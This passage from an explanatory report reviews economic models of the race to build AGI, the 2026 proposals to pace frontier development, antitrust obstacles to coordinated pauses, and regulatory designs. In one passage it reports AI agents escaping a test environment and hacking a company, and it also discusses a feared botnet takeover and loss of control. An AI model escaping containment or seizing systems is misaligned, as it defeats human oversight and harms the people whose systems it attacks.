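A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety, rather than exchanging safety for speed at a fixed rate as in the older model. More speed gives the firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, and more safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

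When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of what it has into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is a stronger result than the counting formula gives, because the risk rises even though the industry has gained no chips or researchers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from somebody reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though each expects to lose if somebody reaches AGI.

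A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows how this seemingly irrational result can happen. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. With four firms and a 15% risk of catastrophe, each firm expects a quarter of 85% of the prize, about $21 billion, minus $15 billion, which leaves about $6 billion. If a fifth firm joins and the risk rises to 20%, each firm expects $16 billion minus $20 billion, a loss of $4 billion. A firm that then drops out does worse, because the other four carry on, the risk only falls back to 15%, and it faces an expected loss of $15 billion with no chance at the prize. All five firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none of them can bring that about alone.

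In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda says that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to keep up, so a firm could want them for selfish reasons.

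Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it.

A calculation much simpler than the paper's model suggests why. Suppose a firm expects to gain $10 billion when somebody reaches AGI, that this has a 20% chance of happening each year, and that the firm discounts future money at 5% a year. Being in the race is then worth 10 × 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or $8 billion. If extra chips double the industry's speed, it is worth $8.9 billion. A firm that cuts safety to finish sooner gives up the chance to let the race continue, and that chance is now worth more, so the firm has more reason to be patient. If the firm instead expects to lose $10 billion when AGI arrives, doubling the speed changes the value of the race from −$8 billion to −$8.9 billion. The only benefit of being careful was delaying that loss, and faster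 rivals shorten the delay, so the firm has less reason not to hurry.

Limiting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, because it could reduce safety work as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But nobody knows whether five American developers are above or below the critical number, which depends on the size of the prize, the risk of catastrophe and how much executives mind that risk. A firm that thinks its methods are safe will believe the industry is below the critical number when it is above it.

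The paper finds several other policies that improve welfare in some circumstances. Consolidation helps by reversing the effects of fragmentation. Commitment helps when a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and spend more on safety, since they should then slow down too. A public developer can also help if it puts safety ahead of speed. Although it adds a competitor, private firms would have less reason to rush, because losing to a careful public project would be less frightening than losing to a reckless company. This benefit depends on the project staying careful once it has its own budget and reputation to defend.

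### Whether two rivals are worse than five

Polborn, a co-author of the paper, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that having any rival creates the danger, but that two competitors is the worst number and adding more makes each one less reckless.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. A more careful player could loosen its restrictions to the same level and become stronger without adding any danger, so all the players end up equally reckless.

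Polborn considers a case in which a player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and technical strength is very likely to decide the contest. In the safest equilibrium, the calculated risk is about 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten, whereas a single developer would take no risk. There is always another equilibrium in which all players drop all restrictions.

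The results differ because the models treat a developer's own share of the risk differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's corner-cutting can hurt it only if it wins, and each team wins less often as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others is fully exposed to the added danger, however many players there are. The benefit of going further shrinks with more players, because a small improvement is less likely to beat them all. With *N* players, the benefit is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

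Polborn's assumption fits dangers that appear once anyone crosses a certain line, such as giving an AI system too much freedom to act. It fits less well with dangers that add up across every AI system in use, including most misuse. So these models support the claim that any competition is riskier than none more strongly than the claim that five developers are riskier than three. A government should therefore worry more about splitting one company into two than about a sixth company joining five others.

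### Why a bigger disaster may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, that the size of the danger may make no difference to whether developers stop. People often assume that developers will stop if the danger becomes large enough.

Tan models a winner-take-all race between two players who can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *q* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, and with probability 1 − *q* it causes a disaster that reduces each player's payoff by *D*. The player who deploys first expects *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −(1 − *q*)*D*. Because the disaster term is the same in both cases, each player prefers to go first whenever *qV* is greater than *I*, whatever the value of *D*.

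With *q* at 80%, a deployment cost of $10 billion and a disaster costing each player $500 billion, a player would race for any prize above $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above $137.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles to $1 trillion, the upper limit rises to $262.5 billion and the lower one doesn't move, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. For the same reason, Tan predicts that a limited disaster, which people hope would serve as a warning, won't stop the race.

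Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that refrains from attacking normally survives, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a reason to refrain. In Tan's AGI race, refraining gives a player no protection.

A player who thinks its rival is less careful has even more reason to hurry. Suppose a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. Going first then reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, that reduction is worth $50 billion to the player, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

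But the cancellation works only if the rival will deploy right away, with the same risk, when the player holds back. If the rival would wait too, holding back means that nobody deploys yet, and *D* becomes a very good reason to wait. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. The suicide region is therefore better evidence that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of disaster than that it always will.

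The argument also requires that a disaster harm the company that causes it no more than it harms the company that waits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead assumes that a firm pays some liability when its own AI causes harm. It studies two firms that can release an AI system now or test it and release it later. When the risk is fairly low, the advantage of being first can push both to release too early. At higher risk, the firms may hold back more than is good for them jointly, each hoping to learn from the other's release. If the risk is high enough, neither releases early.

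Correlation between the developers' technologies lowers the total risk in the counting formula, but in Choi and colleagues' model it makes a premature release more likely. A firm gains most from releasing early when both technologies turn out to be safe, because otherwise it has no rival to get ahead of. Both are safe more often when the technologies are similar.

Tan proposes liability as one remedy. A developer would have to deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate. Fully closing the suicide region would take a deposit of twice *D*, or $1 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region. Guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the prize would also close it, but that would require a large concession from the winner.

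### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two problems in the opening example: a developer ignores the danger to its rivals, and it gains by taking their customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

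Three racing developers use half their computing power this way and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. The risk is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four or five.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the month is worth waiting if it lowers the total hazard over the period by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting paid later. A racing developer needs a reduction of about 8.3 points: 0.25 for getting paid later, 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the other two developers, and 7.5 for the customers and market leadership it could win by being early.

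If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but fully accounted for the danger they created for one another, the risk would fall to 33%. Either change alone would remove more than half the risk because the two problems make each other worse. A developer that bears only a third of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

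The starting risk of 75% is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, and sets the strength of the competition so that the model produces this share. The results help show how the parts fit together, but they are not a forecast. Averaged over the order in which the two problems are removed, the prize explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule in the main case, but about 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

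In this model too, the number of companies doesn't by itself determine how much risk developers take. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This suggests that having several developers is dangerous mainly because one of them can win. Real open models don't achieve this level of sharing, since companies publish late and keep some research secret, and what they do publish also informs rivals abroad.

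### The assumed price of safety

All these models assume that greater safety means slower development, and none of them can be used to test that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability one for one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take both from the same budget. In Tan's model, safety improves only while a player waits.

The assumption that safety work slows a developer down is often reasonable, since a chip running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. But some safety work, such as making AI agents follow instructions reliably, earns back its cost by making the product more useful.

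The risk depends heavily on how much precautions slow a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, five teams that know nothing about their capabilities and have full enmity face a 60% chance of disaster when *μ* is 2. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the same reasoning would give a risk of 20%. If it slowed a team only two fifths as much as in the original model, the teams would choose total safety without any agreement or law. Research that reduces the delay from precautions could therefore do as much good as reducing the number of competitors. The argument from competition applies most strongly to precautions that cause long delays and that customers don't reward.

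Even if safety slows development, racing may not be in a developer's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing sacrifices some safety but denies that the result is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The models above take the benefits of winning as an input. A reader who expects leads to stay as short as they have been should therefore use a much smaller value than one who expects recursive self-improvement to let a leader pull away.

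The models also treat each developer as a single rational decision-maker that knows the odds, although people within real companies disagree about the danger, and some resign or speak publicly. Most of the models leave out regulators, and Gan's also leaves out the benefits to customers. The models can show that careful people might rationally take too much risk, but judging whether developers have done so requires evidence of their actual conduct.

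Most of these models also assume that each developer chooses only once. Real developers can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and these firms can sometimes sustain a joint pause.

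## The case for slowing down together, or stopping

In most of the race models, developers would go slower if they could bind one another to do the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand people who work for frontier AI developers asked the US government to help make that possible. An early version had 1,171 signatures. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count a day later, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, later put the number at about 1,337.

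The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signatories wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time" if AI research becomes automated, and that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. One such tool would be a reliable way to check that a rival had slowed down.

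The signatories did not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The statement was fairly easy to sign because it committed nobody to slowing down.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

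METR's later assessment supports the first reason, at least for Anthropic. The second reason is a forecast based on one incident, and it depends on how quickly agents become more capable and whether defenders improve too.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that this would include offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The step matters for the rest of the plan because a company has little reason to obey a limit on the pace of development if it can't tell whether its rivals are obeying it.

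Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

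Pacing in this sense means that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. It doesn't mean halting training.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

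This argument is good for laboratory research but less convincing for institutions. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to verify a slowdown, which the signatories were still asking for three years later. The argument could also justify waiting forever, because next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. Anyone who favours slowing now also has to think that next year's models might be too dangerous to study safely.

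### What the rival chiefs endorsed

Three rival leaders responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

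Altman's promise was the most specific. He also welcomed federal safety requirements and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The others gave general support, and Berkowitz noted that the companies might not agree on what "slow" meant. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster.

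Sacks, who had left the government by then, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for it. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Each company could slow down alone, but they might break the law if they agreed to do it together.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Anthropic had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June in *When AI builds itself*. It expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a pause.

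Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. If four bakers agree to bake less bread, its price goes up, and a court won't consider whether they did it for public health. A coordinated pause is similar in form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

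How much legal risk the companies run depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are notified, so that they can pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and reduce it, and resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in several versions:

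| Version | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing: each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
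| Formal agreement | Companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |

A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, notify and check one another, and punish anyone who cheats. But these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists, so the pauses with the least legal risk are also the easiest for a company to abandon.

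Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The size of the danger does set AI apart, but the harm to outsiders is less distinctive, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

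Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when the rival leaders publicly endorsed the essay.

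Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak antitrust case can deter companies from pausing together, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damages. Suppose a court found that an unlawful pause had cost 40 million subscribers $5 each a month for six months. The damages would be $1.2 billion, and the companies would owe $3.6 billion. A company's lawyers might well advise it to slow down alone or not at all.

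### Who could make it legal

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned whether companies asking for both regulation and exemptions were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

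A company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably ask for both a law that requires it and an antitrust exemption that lets companies agree to it. But an exemption lets the companies choose the terms, and a broad one could cover agreements that have little to do with safety.

Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He wants the Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, but many wanted official guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. One of them warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

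Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is plausible for sharing test methods or warning a rival about a flaw, since neither limits what anyone can sell. An agreement to limit the speed of AI development is harder to protect. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and customers still could.

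Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

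Even people who would rather leave the details to the companies may need government involvement. A company can slow down alone without permission, but a binding agreement between rivals probably needs at least official guidance, and a statute would protect it far better.

### Stopping altogether

Some people think slowing down is not enough. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in a San Francisco court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs say they are suing to keep the companies from "continuing their unlawful path to disaster". Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

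They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the blog reported on them a day after the filing.

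The case looks difficult to win. No American statute plainly forbids building a more capable model, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that building one breaks a more general duty. A judge may also hesitate to decide the future of an industry that Congress has not regulated. But unlike a private pause, a court order would bind all five companies at once, and none could be accused of conspiracy for obeying it.

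In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, make a more sweeping case for stopping. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so can't choose the goals a system ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. They think a superintelligence with goals its makers didn't intend would probably have no use for people and would be able to kill them in pursuit of something else, and humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

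If they are right, the number of developers hardly matters. In the earlier example, where each developer had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from five developers to one removed most of the total risk. If each has a 95% chance, the same change only lowers the total risk from nearly 100% to 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are safe only if no one builds superintelligence, so they want an international ban on building it, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips everywhere.

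Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects both the estimate and the reasoning behind it. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it is not a fixed probability. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

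The main disagreement is over whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Amodei thinks they will, so he values an extra year or two. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on systems too weak to take over would have to work on the first system that could. To them, today's models might still be the bacteria in Amodei's comparison. Experiments on current models can't settle this, although repeated success at predicting how each new generation will behave would favour Amodei's view.

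Critics also call a worldwide halt politically impossible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a fairly pessimistic view of international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. The employees' statement is a small example of how quickly opinion can change. No laboratory paused in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 several of the laboratories' chief scientists wanted the tools for slowing down.

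### What the extra time would be for

A slowdown is useful only if people use the extra time. Amodei wants developers to spend it improving interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tightening their security and building models whose alignment they can trust more. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

Slowing down can also prolong exposure to danger. Suppose developers would otherwise spend two years with dangerous systems that they don't yet know how to control. If the hazard of a catastrophe is 5% a year, the chance of one over that period is about 9.5%. If they stretch the period to four years, the slowdown reduces that chance only if the average hazard falls below 2.5% a year. Time gained before systems become that dangerous is much more valuable, because researchers can learn without adding much risk. This favours slowing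 early over waiting for unmistakable proof of danger.

A complete halt could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. If chipmakers kept producing while developers paused, the first company to resume could train a far larger model than any before it, and researchers would have little chance to study the steps in between. A slower but steady pace would largely avoid this, as would a halt that also limited the supply of chips.

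### The cost of waiting

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would mean more deaths that AI could have prevented.

A rough calculation can compare the lives a slowdown might lose with those it might save. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and a slowdown postponed this by a year, 20 million more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save the same number on average. A year's delay that cut the chance by a full percentage point would save four times as many lives as it lost, even leaving out future generations.

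But the result depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it killed 1% of people instead of everyone, the same delay would have to cut its probability by 25 percentage points. Preventing a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage but killed few people wouldn't justify the delay on this measure. So the case for slowing down rests mostly on the worst outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

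By the same arithmetic, a twenty-year halt would mean losing 400 million lives, and it would have to cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points to make up for them. Yudkowsky and Soares would readily accept that trade. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2% would refuse it, because the halt could cut the risk by two points at most.

These figures probably overstate the harm from a modest slowdown. Doctors and drug companies could keep using existing models, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt what AI can already do. Slower frontier development would delay some cures by less than the full year, because trials and hospitals would have held them up anyway.

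### Whether slowing down suits the leaders

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and thinks Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the company was not worried enough to delay its plans to go public. He also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

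A slowdown can protect the leader or help its rivals catch up, depending on the rule. Suppose the leader is seven points ahead on a capability index and everyone improves by 14 points a year, which makes the lead worth six months. A rule that halves everyone's speed makes the same lead worth a year. If the rule instead slows only the most capable models, so that the leader gains seven points a year while its rival still gains 14, the rival catches up in a year. A government that wanted to slow the frontier without entrenching Anthropic or OpenAI could choose the second kind of rule, but this would make the race closer, which is more dangerous in some of the models of AI races.

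A selfish motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong, either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a company in a race that everyone expects to regret can want binding limits for its own benefit. The motive is still a good reason not to let the company write the limits.

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. Karpf argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who gets full employee pay from Anthropic's investors won't be independent. METR's work that autumn partly supports both men. METR published findings awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

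By November, Amodei had moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. He proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

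## The case for binding rules on private companies

A law can hold rival companies to the same standard at once, which they can't safely do by agreement. In the earlier example, each of four developers skipped a month of testing to take customers from the others. If a law makes all four test for the month, each gives up the $1 billion it would have made by selling sooner, but avoids an expected loss of $8 billion and loses no customers to the others.

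The law also has to make cheating unprofitable. A developer that skipped the month while the other three obeyed would gain $3 billion. If the regulator catches half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed $6 billion. Giving the regulator power to stop the sale may work better, because it removes the gain.

A rule covers only the precautions it names, so developers that must all test their models for biological weapons risks can still compete by cutting their security budgets. A law's effect therefore depends largely on what it requires, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that fails to comply.

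### Disclosure

The lightest binding rule requires developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they find, and to report serious incidents to the government. Anthropic (2026) proposed detailed legislation of this kind in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would publish a safety framework, a "system card" describing the tests on each significantly more capable model, and a report on overall risk at least every six months. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model.

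Anthropic proposes a demanding standard: someone who reads only the public risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as someone with all the company's information. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic did not have enough information to do that.

Disclosure is the easiest rule to introduce, since companies already publish disclosure documents. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this point in a line-by-line analysis of OpenAI's proposals. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework won't learn whether its report omitted anything. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy of the report with a regulator.

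Under a law that requires only disclosure, a company would face a fine for hiding a test result but could release a model it had truthfully reported to be dangerous.

### Testing, and the power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with Anthropic's framework, Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He supported disclosure earlier because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a law based on a wrong guess would have created useless paperwork. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos model has now shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow.

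He would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new airliner design before it can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

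Eight days earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed federal testing that could not block a model's release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

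The main differences are these:

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later a government agency | CAISI, with certified private assessors making periodic checks |
| When | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment | Before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise |
| If a model is too dangerous | An agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | CAISI recommends changes, and the developer decides |
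| If testers run out of time | The lack of time counts as a violation | The developer may release without penalty |
| State laws | They stay unless a federal law is at least as strong, and even then Congress overrides only the overlapping parts | Congress overrides those that cover the same frontier risks |

OpenAI's proposed test would delay every company equally, but it wouldn't set a result at which they all had to stop. After a bad result, each developer would still have to choose between fixing the model, at the risk of losing customers to a rival, and releasing it as it was. Publicity might push the developer to fix it. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't been through a recognised safety evaluation, but this would only give companies a reason to take the test, not to act on the result.

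The deadline weakens the plan further. Khan points out that the requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with frontier releases. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. Under OpenAI's plan, if Congress underfunded CAISI, it would in effect suspend the testing requirement without repealing it.

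OpenAI's reluctance to give officials a veto is still reasonable. An agency that can block a model can also punish a company the president dislikes. To limit this risk, Anthropic suggests several safeguards lawmakers could adopt, such as requiring the agency to persuade a court before it acts, or to rely on outside evaluations instead of its own view of a model's risk. Relying on outside evaluations would make the regime much weaker than aviation regulation, because the FAA can judge an aircraft for itself. If the evaluator missed a danger, the agency could do little about it.

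The choice of evaluator would then matter a great deal, and companies would want a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Khan raises the simpler possibility of having government staff do the assessments. With only about five frontier developers to assess, they might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

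### Licences

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission to train or run models above a set level of danger. Inspectors would visit, and the regulator could suspend the licence if the developer's safeguards became inadequate. Because a licence applies to a company or an activity rather than to one product, it can cover a model that a company uses only internally, which a test before public release would miss.

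*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, contains much of what a licensing authority would need. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The scale would be modeled on how the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities and how health officials classify laboratories that handle pathogens. Examiners would work inside the companies.

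The drawback of licensing developers is that a licensing office decides who may compete. It could delay a newcomer for years without finding anything wrong with its models. Anthropic proposes exploring licences for evaluators, which would pose less of this risk.

### Liability that rivals share

Ordinary liability covers only part of the largest harms because of the judgment-proof problem. A proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) would make the other frontier companies pay the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Courts would apply the rule after a disaster, but each company would have reason beforehand to worry about its rivals' carelessness as well as its own.

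In the earlier example, a $400 billion developer could pay only a tenth of the damage it caused. If four rivals of the same size also had to contribute everything they had, victims could recover half, but the whole industry would be bankrupt.

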